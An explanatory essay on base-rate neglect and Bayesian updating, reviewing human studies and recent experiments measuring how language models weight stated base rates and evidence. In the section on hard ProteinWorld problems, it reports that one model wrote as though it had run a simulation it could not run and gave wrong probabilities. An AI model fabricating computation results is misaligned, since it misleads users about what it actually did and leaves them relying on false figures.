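# Do Language Models Neglect Base Rates?

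## Base rates, Bayes' rule and the outside view

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in a given group. If one woman in a hundred at a screening clinic has breast cancer, the base rate of breast cancer in that group is 1%. Base-rate neglect is the error of giving this figure too little weight when judging a single case, so that the judgment rests almost entirely on a positive test or a vivid description. Psychologists have documented the error in people since the early 1970s, but they have disagreed for decades about how common it is and whether it is always an error.

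Large language models can estimate the probability of a diagnosis or an election outcome. They learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human tendency to neglect base rates, but they can also do arithmetic, which may be enough to avoid the error, at least in textbook problems. To find out, we need a definition of neglect precise enough to measure. That definition starts from Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a probability should change given new evidence.

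### The mammogram problem in odds form

The usual illustration is a medical screening problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, describe a version they gave to practising physicians. Among women aged 40, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% probability of testing positive on a mammogram, and a woman without it has a 10% probability. If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has breast cancer?

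The calculation is shortest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. These are the prior odds, because they describe the hypothesis (she has cancer) before the evidence (the test) comes in. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Bayes' rule in odds form is a single multiplication:

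posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/99 × 8 = 8/99

Odds of 8 to 99 equal a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. The positive test makes cancer far more likely, but cancer is still improbable because it was so unlikely before the test.

Someone who ignored the base rate would in effect start from odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. Only 8% of physicians gave an estimate near 7.5% when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage presented the problem in percentages, but 46% did when the problem used counts of women instead.

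### A weight on the base rate

Few people land exactly on 7.5% or on 89%, so it helps to have a scale between the two. Logarithms supply one, because they turn the multiplication into a sum. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit of 1% is −4.60 and the logarithm of 8 is 2.08. They add up to −2.52, which is the logit of 7.5%. An answer that departs from Bayes' rule then fits a slightly looser equation:

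logit(answer) = c + w·logit(base rate) + v·log(likelihood ratio)

Here the base-rate weight w is how far the log-odds of the answer move when the log-odds of the base rate move by one unit. The weight on the evidence is v, and c is a lean towards yes or no that doesn't depend on the numbers. An answer that follows Bayes' rule has w = 1, v = 1 and c = 0, while one that neglects the base rate completely has w = 0. The idea is old in economics and psychology. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) credits Grether (1980) with the form in which the prior and the likelihood each have a free exponent. After taking logarithms, those exponents are w and v.

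Suppose that someone gives the base rate half its proper weight and does everything else correctly, so w = 0.5, v = 1 and c = 0. The sum is −2.30 + 2.08 = −0.22, and the answer is about 45%, six times the correct one. Even w = 0.9 gives 11%. The error is large because 1% is far from even odds. With a base rate of 50%, the logit is zero, so w drops out of the equation and neglect is undetectable.

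Scoring answers only as right or wrong would treat the 11% and the 89% the same. A worse problem with relying on one answer is that many combinations of c, w and v can produce it. An answer of 45% fits someone who gives the base rate half weight, but it fits equally well someone who gives it full weight and reads the test as about twice as strong on the log scale (v = 2.1). To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the base rate, hold the rest of the problem fixed, and see how far the answer moves.

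*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) does this with language models. Jhang presents each newly written scenario with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, then fits a straight line with slope w through the logits of the three answers. In the mammogram problem, the same three base rates would give the following results for several ways of answering.

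| Way of answering | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Slope (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.5% | 47% | 77% | 1 |
| Half weight on the base rate | 45% | 73% | 84% | 0.5 |
| No weight on the base rate | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| False-positive rate misread as 5% | 14% | 64% | 87% | 1 |
| Half weight on the test | 2.8% | 24% | 55% | 1 |
| Detection rate times base rate | 0.8% | 8% | 24% | 0.98 |
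| Detection rate plus false-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The answers in the six rows below the first are wrong at every base rate, but their slopes range from 0 to 1. A person who misreads the false-positive rate, for example, always overstates the risk but still adjusts to changes in the base rate exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

### Errors that resemble neglect

The last two rows of the table come from a real physician. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes a 59-year-old clinic director who reached 90% on the mammogram problem by adding 80% and 10%. Someone who read the test correctly but ignored the base rate would answer 89%. Varying the base rate would not distinguish the two methods, since both have a slope of zero. Both count as neglect by the definition used here, but the causes differ, and changing the false-positive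 rate would show the difference. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the physician's sum would drop to 85%, while the other answer would rise to 94%, because a positive result from a more specific test is stronger evidence.

On the next problem, about a disease of the spine, the same physician said the prevalence of 5% was irrelevant, then multiplied the detection rate by it (making an error of a factor of ten). This method leaves out the healthy people who test positive, so its answers are much too low. Its slope is still almost exactly 1. Because a slope near 1 doesn't prove the reasoning is sound, Jhang also considers the line's intercept and the average distance between the answers and the Bayesian ones. The episode also has some bearing on how to read explanations, since the physician's remark about the base rate didn't match how the calculation used it.

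Confusing two probabilities probably leads to wrong answers more often than adding them does. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer recount an informal study that David Eddy reported in 1982, with nearly the same figures as above (a detection rate of 79% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%). Of 100 physicians, 95 put the probability of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 7.7%. Eddy thought most of them had mistaken the chance of a positive test given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive test. If he was right, they left out the false-positive rate as well as the base rate, so "neglect of the base rate" describes only part of the mistake.

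A mistaken belief about the base rate can look like neglect. Someone who believed that 9% of the women had cancer and applied Bayes' rule correctly would answer 45%, the same as someone who gave the correct base rate half weight. When the problem states the base rate, this explanation is hard to defend unless the person disbelieved the figure. When it does not, experimenters need to ask people separately what they believe the base rate is, to distinguish ignorance of it from failure to use it. The slope only partly separates the two. Even people who apply Bayes' rule perfectly to their own beliefs will show a slope below 1 if they overstate how common rare outcomes are and understate how common frequent ones are. Their slope stays at 1 if they overstate all base rates by the same factor in odds.

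Conservatism is giving too little weight to new evidence. In the classic demonstration, which Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at around 70%. The correct answer is about 97%. Because the two bags start at even odds, the base-rate weight has no effect, and the whole shortfall comes from v, the weight on the evidence, which works out at about 0.25.

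When the starting odds are uneven, neglect leaves an answer too far from the base rate, while conservatism leaves it too close. Shavit points out that a person who stays too near the base rate may be overweighting it or underweighting the evidence, and the behaviour alone does not show which. A person can also make both errors. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research as showing that people tend to underweight both the base rate and the evidence, to a degree that varies with the person and the situation. In the mammogram problem, giving half weight to each produces an answer of 22%. Anyone who shades every answer towards 50% out of caution will have both w and v below 1. A study that estimated only w would report this as base-rate neglect, which is correct under the definition, but would miss that the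 evidence was underweighted just as much.

### What people do

The modern study of base-rate neglect began with Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, or how closely a case resembles the typical member of a group. In one experiment, graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a student, Tom W., as orderly, rather dull and fond of science-fiction puns. They then ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students also had a low opinion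 of the kind of personality test that supposedly produced the sketch, so they had little justification for letting it outweigh the relative sizes of the fields.

The lawyer-engineer problem is a tighter test because Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate. They told participants that the short descriptions they would read were drawn at random from a set of 100 professionals. One group was told that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants then estimated the probability that each man described was an engineer. The strength of a description as evidence is hard to measure, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when their answers are compared. The odds on "engineer" should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times as high in the second group. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about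 84%.

The average answers were 50% and 55%. The base-rate weight is the difference in logits between them, 0.20, divided by the logarithm of 5.44, which is 1.69. This gives about 0.12, a rough figure because it rests on averages over five descriptions. With no description, participants used the base rate correctly and said 30% and 70%. With a description written to contain no clue to the man's profession, they disregarded the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

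Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had drawn too strong a lesson from such results. This was partly because he read the literature, including the lawyer-engineer problem, as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or when the base rates are reliable compared with the other information. The small difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. A researcher can therefore conclude from the same answers either that people use base rates, by testing whether w is 0, or that people neglect them, by testing whether w is 1. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, accepts that the interpretation of the literature depends on which of these hypotheses a researcher starts from. Reporting the size of w makes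 this part of the dispute much less important.

Koehler also objects to using Bayes' rule as the standard, and measuring w does not answer that objection. Few real tasks fit the textbook model cleanly, and it is inappropriate to fault people for departing from Bayes' rule without checking the model's assumptions or asking what they were trying to achieve. One such assumption is that the likelihood ratio stays the same when the base rate changes. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage show that this can fail, because mammograms detect a smaller share of cancers in younger women, who also have a lower base rate of breast cancer. A doctor who allowed for this would correctly change their estimate by more than the base rate alone could justify. Koehler adds that in some settings the specific evidence already includes the information in the base rate, so ignoring the base rate does not make the answer less accurate.

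This seems a good reason to be careful about the norm of w = 1 when the experimenter has not fixed every number, but a weaker reason to abandon it when they have. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, makes roughly this case. It accepts that methods should broaden but defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful.

Later experiments suggest that group averages gave a misleading picture of how individuals use base rates. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, participants combined base rates with personality descriptions in problems whose Bayesian answers were 25%, 50% and 75%. The median responses of 25%, 50% and 60% suggest good use of base rates, but individual answers were off by about 20 percentage points on average. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate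 neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested people on a much wider range of problems than the usual ones with very rare conditions and accurate tests, and modelled each participant separately. The participants fell into two clusters, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely took it into account.

A group's average answer may not describe any of its members. If half of a group answers 7.5% to the mammogram problem and the other half answers 89%, the mean is 48%, close to the 45% that would result if everyone gave the base rate half weight. An average over several language models, or over repeated answers from one model, can mislead in the same way.

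### Reference classes and the outside view

In all these experiments someone supplied the base rate, or participants could guess it from common knowledge. In ordinary life people usually have to work out which base rate to look for. Suppose a couple want to know whether their new kitchen will be ready in six weeks. They could take the inside view and estimate from the particulars of their own project, allowing a week to strip the old room, two for pipes and wiring, and three for cabinets and tiles. Or they could take the outside view and estimate from the record of similar projects. If five of the builder's last twenty kitchens were ready within six weeks, the base rate is 25%. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, the group of cases from which the base rate comes. All renovations in houses of the same age would be another possible class with another base rate, and choosing between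 them is often difficult.

An estimate from the outside view can change with evidence about the particular case. Suppose all the materials have already arrived, which happens twice as often on jobs that finish on time as on jobs that run late. The odds of finishing on time rise from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Forecasters who advise starting with the outside view and adjusting for the particulars are recommending the same procedure as in the mammogram problem, with rougher numbers.

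The rougher numbers make measurement harder. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a delivery of cabinets, so there is no Bayesian answer to compare with 40%. But researchers can later check whether the kitchen was ready, so they often grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the couple give a 40% chance that the kitchen will be ready on time and it is late, their score is (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16.

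Over many cases, base-rate neglect greatly increases the average Brier score when the outcome is rare. A doctor who told every woman with a positive mammogram that her risk was 7.5% would have an expected Brier score of 0.07. One who told them all 89% would score 0.73. The first doctor would also be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, since about 7.5% of those women do have cancer. But a poor Brier score on real events can result from a badly chosen reference class or misread evidence as easily as from giving the base rate too little weight, and the score alone doesn't show which is the cause.

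## Experiments in which the model is given every number

The most direct way to test a language model for base-rate neglect is to give it a problem like the mammogram one, with the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate all stated, and compare its answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. The model doesn't have to know or guess any of the figures, so an error must come from how it read or combined them. Researchers started doing this soon after ChatGPT appeared. Krohling, for instance, tested it on structured Bayesian problems in 2023. Results from models of that age are now out of date, but they help show how fast the errors shrank and how loosely the term "base-rate neglect" can be used in a test suite.

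### Older models and a loose label

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen questions from the psychology of judgment to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all released before 2025. Ten questions were about beliefs and six were about preferences, such as choices between gambles. For their main comparison, they asked each question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or other.

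On the belief questions, newer and larger models did much better. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B did so for five. On the preference questions, however, newer and larger models made more of the typical human choices, so their answers did not become less human-like in general.

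One of their other tasks resembles a test of base-rate neglect. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series and had to forecast the next ones. If successive values are unrelated, the best forecast is the long-run average, however unusual the latest value was, so the average serves as the base rate. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) kept their forecasts too close to the latest value, as people do. The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were nearly right one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. Telling the larger models what kind of process had generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

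Only one of the ten belief questions has the label "base rate neglect", and it asks for a probability rather than a choice. Repeating one question a hundred times measures how consistently a model answers it, but not how much weight the model gives the base rate, because the base rate never changes. Sorting the answers into three categories also loses information. An answer of 45% to the mammogram problem is exactly what half weight on the base rate produces, but it would presumably count as "other" because it is neither the rational answer nor the usual human one. Claude 3 Opus gave some "other" answers to this problem.

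Base-rate neglect also needs to be distinguished from the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. A test suite could easily group the two, because psychologists have traced both to representativeness. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, many people think that Linda, described as a politically committed philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The problem gives no base rate, so researchers can't vary one to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

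Jhang tested the same models for both errors and found that a model can make the conjunction error without neglecting base rates. One experiment used 20 new character sketches. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability that the person had some unlikely attribute, and the probability that they had both that attribute and a fitting one. The second probability cannot be higher than the first. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, put it 13 percentage points higher on average, and gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, put it almost 10 points higher. Both models had base-rate weights of almost exactly 1, so a test suite that used a conjunction problem to measure base-rate neglect would have wrongly reported serious neglect in both.

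### Changing a stated base rate

Jhang's base-rate experiment, from November 2026, is the best test so far of whether current models neglect a base rate stated in the problem. The main run used 20 scenarios, each with three base rates (1%, 10% and 30%) and two tests. One test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 9 and the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. The other detects 80% and wrongly flags 5%, so its likelihood ratio is 16 and the correct answers are 13.9%, 64% and 87.3%.

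Every problem came in two versions, one stating probabilities and the other stating natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in an imagined population (here, 10,000 people). With a base rate of 1% and the first test, 100 people have the condition and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 others also test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader needs only one addition and one division. That is probably a large part of why natural frequencies helped the physicians in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study.

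Jhang tested five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and asked each question in a fresh conversation without tools or web search. The table gives the average base-rate weights for both presentations, and the average distance from the Bayesian answer for the problems stated in probabilities. For the last two columns, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average as its answer.

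| Model | Weight, probabilities | Weight, natural frequencies | Error (points) | Weight, five estimates | Error, five estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
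| gpt-oss-120b | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.002 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

When the models gave a single answer, they did not neglect base rates. They gave the base rate a weight of about 1, compared with about 0.12 in the lawyer-engineer experiment. Bad reasoning can also produce a weight of 1, but the errors here were too small for that. Stating the problems in natural frequencies made no difference, because the models had no errors left to correct.

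Jhang had planned formal tests of whether the weights fell below 1 and whether natural frequencies raised them. In a pilot, all 48 single answers from every configuration were within one point of the correct figure, so Jhang dropped those tests and reports the numbers only as a description. That seems reasonable and hardly weakens the result. A more important limitation is that no base rate was above 30%, so the experiment doesn't cover common conditions, where neglect would make answers too low instead of too high.

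### The importance of written working

Qwen3-8B did this well even though it is small and Jhang ran it with its reasoning mode switched off. The wording of the request probably explains much of this. The probability had to go on the last line of the answer, which left room for a calculation above it.

Several models did far worse when Jhang put the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate into short stories and asked for a single estimate. Only gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, and its average error was 0.07 points. The others were off by an average of 11 points (Google's Gemma 4 26B), 16 (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024), 24 (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 120B) and 26 (Qwen3-8B). These averages include some unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 7, which may have made the task harder. But Qwen3-8B's single estimates were no better on the ordinary scale of 0 to 100, where they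 were off by 37 points.

Some of these errors may be base-rate neglect. On the ordinary scale, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers to the stories, across four ways of asking, roughly matched one of the three percentages in the text. If the model was repeating the detection rate, it was making the mistake that Eddy suspected in physicians, and its answer would not change with the base rate. It would be ignoring the test if it was repeating the base rate. Jhang counts both kinds of match together and doesn't estimate base-rate weights for the stories, so the errors could be of either kind or neither.

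In a later experiment with four models, using a scale of 0 to 13 reduced the share of answers that matched a percentage in the problem from 31% to under 1%, but increased the average error by almost 7 points.

Asking for the arithmetic did reduce errors. In another experiment, Jhang gave Bayesian problems to Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. Their average error was 5.05 points when they gave one direct estimate and 0.76 when the prompt asked them to work through the calculation.

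A more specific template for the stories had mixed effects. Models had to give a starting probability, the shift due to the evidence, and then a final estimate, and were told not to copy the background percentages. Nemotron's error fell from 24 points to 17, but Gemma's rose from 11 to 15 and GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25. Apparently, writing down a starting probability helps much less than doing the calculation, though the warning against copying may also have kept some models from giving the correct figure.

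Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, make a cleaner comparison by running the same models on the same problems with reasoning on and off. They also tested a task closer to research than interpreting a single medical test, in which the model receives several pieces of evidence in turn and has to revise its probabilities after each one.

One task, ProteinWorld, consists of invented worlds with eight fictional proteins. The prompt gives a starting probability for each protein and describes how its hidden attributes vary. Each experiment reveals something about the attributes, and the model must say how probable each protein now is. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. For each protein, that attribute's values follow a bell curve with a stated mean and variance, so the likelihood of a result under a protein is the height of that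 protein's curve at the observed value.

In one small example, four proteins start out equally probable, and an experiment gives a value of −1.47 for one attribute. This result is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. The correct probabilities are therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to answer without reasoning, and exactly the correct figures when it could reason first.

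The hasty answer is a large error, but it can't be base-rate neglect, because the starting odds were even. The model moved the log-odds in the earlier equation only about 17% as far as it should have, given the evidence, which is the same kind of shortfall as in Edwards's poker-chip experiment.

The same contrast held over 40 runs with up to six experiments each. Filbry and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something that could still be true. Without reasoning, all five models soon moved away from the correct probabilities. Two were older models, Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4, and three were from 2026. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models kept the divergence close to zero however many experiments they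 had seen. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases in which they ran out of space before finishing. They also used thousands of words of reasoning to recheck answers that were already correct.

The models used their probabilities to decide which experiment to run next, so bad updating had practical consequences. Without reasoning, their final probability for the true protein was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning matched the ideal agent.

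The other task was the game of 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. The true likelihoods for questions like "Does it swim?" aren't known, so Filbry and colleagues used the model's own estimates. Suppose the model gives an otter a 0.9 probability of a yes to that question and a 0.8 probability of a yes to "Is it smaller than a dog?" After two yeses, the otter's probability should be 0.9 × 0.8, divided by the sum of the corresponding products for all the remaining animals, including the otter. The researchers compared this with the probability the model gave when it considered all the questions and answers at once. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could pass even if they were inaccurate.

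Reasoning helped here too, but less completely. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Neither task measures the base-rate weight. In 20 Questions, every candidate animal starts out equally probable. The ProteinWorld prompts state a prior, but the worked examples all use equal ones. The study is good evidence that reasoning models can combine stated likelihoods correctly, and that models answering immediately often can't. It would have been more useful for studying neglect if the proteins had been given unequal priors, such as 1% and 30%.

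### Asking for several estimates

People's estimates sometimes improve when they make more than one and average them. Jhang's results suggest that doing the same with a language model usually makes its estimates worse on Bayesian problems.

In the main experiment, asking for five weighted estimates increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's error from almost nothing to 1 point and lowered its base-rate weight to 0.94. GPT-6.1 was unaffected because it put all the weight on a single value every time, whereas Sonnet spread its estimates out. Estimates spread around 8% have more room above than below, so their average tends to be too high. For the same reason, an average around 87% tends to be too low. This moves answers near both ends towards the middle, so the slope falls below 1. If this explanation is right, the slight "neglect" in the table comes from averaging and has little to do with how Sonnet treats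 base rates.

For weaker models the damage was greater, and averaging was not the main cause. The later experiment with Qwen3-8B, Gemma, Nemotron and Spark compared four requests:

| Request | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Work through the arithmetic | 0.76 |
| Give one direct estimate | 5.05 |
| Give several estimates | 7.75 |
| Give several estimates with weights | 10.51 |

The headline figure in Jhang's abstract, 2.75 points, is the difference between the last two rows. It shows how much worse the model did when asked for several estimates and their weights than when asked for the estimates alone. The model did 5.46 points worse with that full request than when asked for one direct estimate.

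Jhang then took the answers from the last row and ignored the weights, counting all the estimates in each answer equally. The error barely changed, from 10.51 to 10.56 points, so the weights had little effect on the accuracy of the final average. The harm came from asking for them, which led the models to produce worse estimates. Why asking had this effect is unknown. The models may have done less of the calculation because the answer format was longer, but the experiment did not test this.

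### When the arithmetic is too hard

The hard version of ProteinWorld shows a limit of reasoning in words. The hidden attributes influence one another, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. Finding the likelihood of a result requires averaging over every combination of attributes the protein might have, and no formula gives the answer. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations, calculates how probable the result is for each, and takes the mean.

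Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025. It set up the problem correctly, identified the need for a simulation, and then wrote as though it had run one, although it had no means of doing so. In one example it assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%, and 10% to the most probable protein. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations and assigned 0% to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. A probability of zero is particularly bad when more evidence is coming, because no likelihood ratio can raise it.

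When the same model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein. Its four probabilities were within 1.4 percentage points of the reference values, which also came from a simulation. Not every reasoning model invents a program's output. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer instead.

These results matter for how people build systems around language models. BED-LLM, a recent framework for choosing informative questions, has the model judge only one question and one hypothesis at a time, then combines the judgments outside the model. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to update in a more Bayesian way. Both approaches assume that a model can't reliably update on its own. Filbry and colleagues found that BED-LLM no longer did consistently better at 20 Questions than asking a reasoning model to do the whole procedure.

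### Answers from separate conversations

Researchers normally collect the answers they need for a base-rate weight in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. This works only if the model would give much the same answer when asked again. In Jhang's base-rate experiment, each configuration answered 48 of the single-estimate questions twice and gave the same answer both times on 41 to 48 of them.

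Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B sets of questions about future events. The answers in each set had to follow a rule of probability to be consistent. In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers to more than half of the question sets broke the rule.

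When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma's in only one of 30. Evidently the models could apply the rules when their earlier answers were in the conversation.

The figures for separate conversations probably make the problem look worse than it is. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, so 50% and 51% for two complementary events would be a violation. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, which alone would produce small mismatches. But rounding can't explain a gap of 10 points in the wrong direction. If a model gives a base rate in one conversation and judges a particular case in another, the two answers may be inconsistent. This matters mainly when the prompt doesn't supply the base rate and the model has to.

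### Familiar problems and obvious calculations

The mammogram problem has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, often with nearly the same figures, so a model could get it right by remembering the answer. The newer studies mostly avoid this. Jhang wrote new scenarios without the classic wording, and Filbry and colleagues generated new proteins, attributes and numbers for every world, so a model can't have memorised the answers in either study.

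A model can still recognise the type of problem, because a base rate, a detection rate and a false-positive rate followed by a request for a percentage look like an exercise in Bayes' rule whatever the story is about. Chadimová and colleagues found in 2024 that models made fewer errors on a modified Linda problem when meaningless strings replaced the words that tended to trigger the bias. That result concerns older models and a different error, but it suggests that performance on a well-known puzzle depends partly on associations with its wording.

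The prompts also supply much of what a person would normally have to work out. Jhang's prompts state that the individual was picked at random from those who tested positive, and that nothing else is known about them. This answers one of Koehler's objections to base-rate experiments, because it makes Bayes' rule clearly the right standard. But it also tells the model that the numbers it has are the ones it needs. A doctor reading a patient's file doesn't have that assurance, and the file rarely includes how common the disease is.

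Another of Jhang's experiments is some evidence that this help matters. The models read about an everyday situation, learned that a particular outcome had followed, and then estimated how likely that outcome was. GPT-6.1 said 100% every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort averaged only about 75%, although they had made almost no errors on the base-rate problems. They may have interpreted the question as being about how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand, which would be a fair reading. Either way, when the question did not call for a calculation, they did not treat a decisive fact in the prompt as settling the answer.

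A base-rate weight of 1 on these problems is evidence that a model can use a base rate when someone has already found the right one and included it in the problem. It is much weaker evidence of how the same model reasons when it has only a vivid description. In tests published in 2024, Li and Rui withheld some of the numbers and found both Bayesian reasoning and judgment by representativeness.

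## Experiments in which some of the numbers are missing

If a prompt says how many engineers there are in a group and then describes one member's personality, it gives no detection rate, so the model has to estimate how strongly the description points to engineering. This requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how common such people are among engineers with how common they are among everyone else. It is much easier to judge how closely the person resembles a typical engineer. Resemblance and probability both fit a scale from 0 to 1, so a judgment of resemblance can replace the probability without the answer looking wrong, even though it leaves out the base rate.

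When a problem doesn't state the likelihood ratio, researchers have no correct answer to compare with the model's. A model might answer 90% because it neglects the base rate or because it treats the description as strong evidence. Researchers have addressed this by changing the base rate while keeping the description fixed, or by asking the model for its own prior and likelihoods and checking whether its posterior follows from them.

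### One description with two base rates

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) varies the base rate in a new version of the lawyer-engineer problem. In one version of the prompt, psychologists have interviewed 75 computer science professors and 25 humanities professors and written a description of each. The model reads one description, said to be chosen at random from the 100, and gives the probability that its subject, Jason, is a computer scientist. Another version of the prompt has 25 computer scientists and 75 humanities professors.

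As in the original problem, the strength a model assigns to the description cancels out when its two answers are compared. The prior odds that the person is a computer scientist are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, so the model's odds should be nine times as high in the first version.

Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of Jason. One gives no clue to his field (he is 30, able and well liked). In another he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, and in the third he is imaginative, emotional and not very technical. They asked a model each question about 300 times and averaged the answers. The table shows the ratio of the odds with the higher base rate to the odds with the lower one. The base-rate weight, in brackets, is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of 9.

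| Model | No clue | Sounds like a computer scientist | Sounds like a humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9 (1) | 9 (1) | 9 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 9 (1) | 1.25 (0.10) | 1.04 (0.02) |
| GPT-4 | 9 (1) | 1.18 (0.08) | 1.02 (0.01) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 (0.99) | 1.68 (0.24) | 1.29 (0.12) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 (0.84) | 2.58 (0.43) | 1.28 (0.11) |
| Mistral Large | 3 (0.50) | 1.62 (0.22) | 1.00 (0) |
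| Llama 3 70B | 9 (1) | 1.52 (0.19) | 1.60 (0.21) |

When the description was stereotyped, the base rate had almost no effect. GPT-4o gave the coding enthusiast a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when three quarters of the professors were computer scientists, and a 74% chance when a quarter were. For both answers to be right, the same description would need a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in the first case and 8.5 in the second.

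People also underweight base rates, but apparently less than the models do. Li and Rui averaged results from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later replications. For stereotyped descriptions, they got a ratio of about 2.0, when the correct ratio was 5.44. That corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.41 on the base rate. Only Gemini matched this weight, and only on the description of the computer scientist.

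The good results in the "no clue" column are as consistent with copying a number from the prompt as with Bayesian reasoning, which is how Li and Rui interpret them. The correct answers there are close to 75% and 25%, and a model would also give these if it just repeated the one relevant percentage in the prompt.

### Could the answers be reasonable?

Li and Rui conclude that the models judged the stereotyped cases by representativeness. This is plausible, but a sensible reader might give the same answers for other reasons.

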